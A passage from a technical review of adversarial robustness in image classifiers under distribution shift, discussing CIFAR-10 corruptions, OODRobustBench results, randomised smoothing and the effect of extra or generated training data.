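Here $n$ is the number of training images, $d$ is the number of values in an image, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $B$ is the largest total difference between two images. Adversarial training makes $\epsilon$ small, and adding training images shrinks the second term.

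The bound is useless as a guarantee for CIFAR-10. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $d$ is 3,072 and $B$ can also be as large as 3,072. For $r = 8/255$, the exponent is over six million, and no realistic number of training images could compensate. The informal argument about pairs of images could still be right when the shift consists of small changes to pixels.

CIFAR-10.1 probably isn't such a shift. In the earlier example of Recht and colleagues' mixture model, the share of hard pictures rises from 10% to 27%, so matching the new pictures to the old ones would pair 17% of the new pictures, all hard, with easy old ones. A clear photograph of a frog and a badly framed one differ by far more than 8/255 in many pixels. The two distributions are therefore far apart by this measure, even though the sets look alike. Yi and colleagues say that the theory doesn't apply to distant distributions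 such as ImageNet-R.

Their image experiments use computed corruptions, where the argument is more plausible. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and with two kinds of attack limit, then tested it at the highest severity:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Average of 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 57.8% | 34.8% | 67.0% | 36.8% |
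| Adversarial, limit on total length | 94.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 51.1% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel value | 93.5% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 41.0% | 16.1% |

The first two networks have nearly equal CIFAR-10 accuracy, so the 13-point improvement on corrupted images is a gain in effective robustness. This improvement is consistent with Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, in which large weights on directions where photographs barely vary make a classifier sensitive to both noise and attacks. Adversarial training reduces those weights.

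But the same training lowered accuracy under fog by 16 to 26 points, so whether it helps depends on the type of corruption. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog and changes of contrast rescale the alterations the network learned to resist. Fog also makes the differences between images smaller, and a network trained to ignore small differences may ignore those too.

Yi and colleagues also tried adversarial training during ImageNet pretraining, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose only from 69.7% to 70.7%. Most of the benefit seems to require adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself.

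### Attacking the shifted images

Anyone deploying a robust network also needs to know whether it will resist attacks on photographs from a new source. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and found that networks with higher robust accuracy on the original test set also had higher robust accuracy on the shifted versions. According to the OODRobustBench project page, however, this analysis covered only three shifts and 39 networks, all ResNets or Wide ResNets.

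Li and colleagues studied 706 networks. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 with alterations limited to 8/255 per value, 239 on CIFAR-10 with the length of the alteration limited to 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet. The rest were trained against other kinds of alteration. The study tests 23 shifts, which do not include STL-10: four changed test sets for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and 15 types of corruption.

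Testing one network takes 80 attacks, because each corruption comes in five severities. AutoAttack would be too slow, so Li and colleagues used a faster attack called MM5. On the leaderboard's networks, MM5 and AutoAttack gave robust accuracies that differed by 0.16 points on average. On shifted images, the two attacks differed by no more than about half a point across the ten networks checked.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points when the attack had a limit on the change to each pixel value, and by 20 points when the limit was on the overall length of the change. On ImageNet, it fell by an average of 27 points. Some shifts caused much larger drops on CIFAR-10 with the per-value limit: 38 points on the renditions in CIFAR-10-R, 32 under low contrast and 30 under fog.

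Robust accuracy can fall because the network misclassifies more images without an attack, or because the attack succeeds more often on the images the network gets right. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. The table below gives this share for the best CIFAR-10 network in Li and colleagues' list and for the networks that Alhamoud and colleagues trained with PGD. The attack limit is 8/255 in the first row and 2/255 in the others.

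| Dataset | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Share surviving the attack, original → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and its shifted sets | 70.7 → 44.4% | 76 → 58% |
| PACS | 76.0 → 56.7% | 82 → 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3 → 34.0% | 73 → 65% |
| VLCS | 58.8 → 47.1% | 74 → 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9 → 4.0% | 74 → 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 83.3 → 61.0% | 87 → 67% |

On PACS, the surviving share falls only slightly, and about 14 of the 19 points of robust accuracy lost come from lower ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, lower ordinary accuracy and a lower surviving share contribute about equally. On the hospital images, ordinary accuracy falls by only four points but robust accuracy falls by 22, so a hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would miss most of the loss.

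Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. This is true relative to ordinary training, which left robust accuracy below 1% on every unseen domain. But robust accuracy on wildlife pictures from new places was still only 4%, or 5.5% with TRADES, which is hardly useful protection.

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested certified robustness, which gives a guarantee instead of relying on an attack to find a network's weak points. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. If the top class has probability $p_A$, the runner-up has probability $p_B$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no alteration shorter than

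$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. In practice the probabilities are estimates from a large sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

On PACS, the average radius for a ResNet-50 was about 6% smaller on unseen domains. This looks much better than the results under attack, but Alhamoud and colleagues describe the average as covering correctly classified images, so it may leave out images that the network gets wrong because of the shift. On hospital images, certified robustness fell about four times as much as on PACS.

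Visual similarity poorly predicted how well certified robustness carried over to a new domain. Alhamoud and colleagues measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections in a network's features. Photographs were the furthest from the other PACS domains by this measure, yet certified robustness carried over to them best. For small translations, the average certified radius was slightly larger on the unseen photographs than on the training domains. This may be because photographs are easier to classify than sketches.

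### Predicting robust accuracy after a shift

For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on the shifted ones with an $R^2$ above 0.9. This doesn't follow from the linear trend in ordinary accuracy, because changing the training method often raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy on the original images doesn't predict robust accuracy on the shifted ones, nor does robust accuracy predict ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy is therefore the better guide for choosing a network that must resist attacks on new photographs.

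The agreement method, which estimates accuracy on shifted images without labels, also seems promising here. Li and colleagues compared pairs of robust networks on attacked images and found that the pairs' rates of agreement on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 lay along a line with an $R^2$ of 0.99. As with ordinary accuracy, a high $R^2$ across a wide range of networks doesn't mean the method can rank the best few.

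The trend is weaker for CIFAR-10-R, fog, contrast and noise, and it weakens further when the worst-performing networks are left out. Some networks also fall far below the trend. HAT, a method designed to lose less ordinary accuracy, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Networks trained with AutoAugment had the same problem, but less severely. Li and colleagues don't explain these failures.

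Adversarial training makes ordinary accuracy under noise more predictable. Li and colleagues report an $R^2$ under Gaussian noise of nearly 0 for ordinary networks and 0.84 for robust ones. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.44 that Miller and colleagues report for isotropic noise, but the improvement is large either way. The Gaussian model suggests this happens because adversarial training keeps the sensitive weights small in every network, so networks of equal accuracy differ less in how they react to noise.

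Li and colleagues extend the trend to a network with perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and predict at most 66% on shifted images. They conclude that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robust accuracy after a shift. This limit depends heavily on the scale. Take two networks from their list, TRADES (52.6% originally and 31.6% after the shift) and BDM (70.7% and 44.4%), and extend the line through them:

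| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Predicted after the shift, raw percentages | Predicted after the shift, probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 65% |
| 99% | 64% | 87% |

Two networks are too few to determine which line is right, and no network in the list comes near 90%. The raw line fits the existing results well, but its limit of 66% is an extrapolation of almost 30 points. It is safer to predict that, at the current slope, ten more points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would add about seven on the shifted images.

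Few methods lift networks above this trend. Vision transformers did best among the architectures tested, and larger networks also gained somewhat. Training designed to improve out-of-distribution accuracy didn't help on its own. CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images, had 83.5% ordinary accuracy on the shifted sets but only 0.5% robust accuracy. One attempt to combine this kind of training with adversarial training treated different attacks as separate training environments. Its robust accuracy after the shift was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for plain adversarial training.

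The overall OOD score on the project's leaderboard averages robust accuracy on shifted images with robust accuracy against unfamiliar attacks on the original images, so a method can score well without being especially robust on shifted images. A method called HE ranks third overall because it resists unfamiliar attacks, though it ranks only 70th by ordinary robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy on shifted images is 32.4%, twelve percentage points below BDM's.

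### Extra and generated training pictures

Adversarial training benefits greatly from more data. The network has to fit each training image under every permitted alteration, which is harder than fitting the images alone, and it can learn to resist attacks on the training images without resisting them on new ones. Extra images give it more examples from which to learn predictions that stay the same when an image is altered.

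Li and colleagues list two methods that other researchers had used on the same model, Wide ResNet-70-16, each with different data. The attack's perturbation has a maximum length of 0.5, so the robust accuracies are not comparable with those measured with a limit of 8/255.

| Method and extra training data | CIFAR-10: ordinary, robust | Shifted images: ordinary, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues' method, no extra data | 90.9%, 74.5% | 74.7%, 52.2% |
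| Gowal and colleagues' method, extra real pictures | 94.7%, 80.6% | 78.8%, 56.2% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' method, generated pictures | 92.4%, 80.4% | 76.0%, 56.8% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' method, extra real pictures | 95.7%, 82.4% | 79.9%, 57.9% |

With Gowal and colleagues' method, training on extra real images raises both ordinary and robust accuracy on the shifted images by about four points. Li and colleagues report that extra data generally raises robust accuracy after a shift by more than the trend predicts, but this pair falls short of the trend. Across the list, each additional point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.9 points on the shifted images, so the six-point gain on CIFAR-10 predicts a gain of about 5.4 points after the shift.

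Adversarial training with generated images gives nearly the same robust accuracy as training with real ones, with a difference of only 1.1 points on the shifted images. The gap in ordinary accuracy is larger, with real images about four points ahead after the shift. This makes sense if the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, since its images would then add more training examples but no new kinds of photograph.

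Some of the advantage of real pictures may also come from overlap with the test sets. The extra pictures commonly used for CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, as do CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Reporting the gain separately for the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 would avoid most of this overlap.
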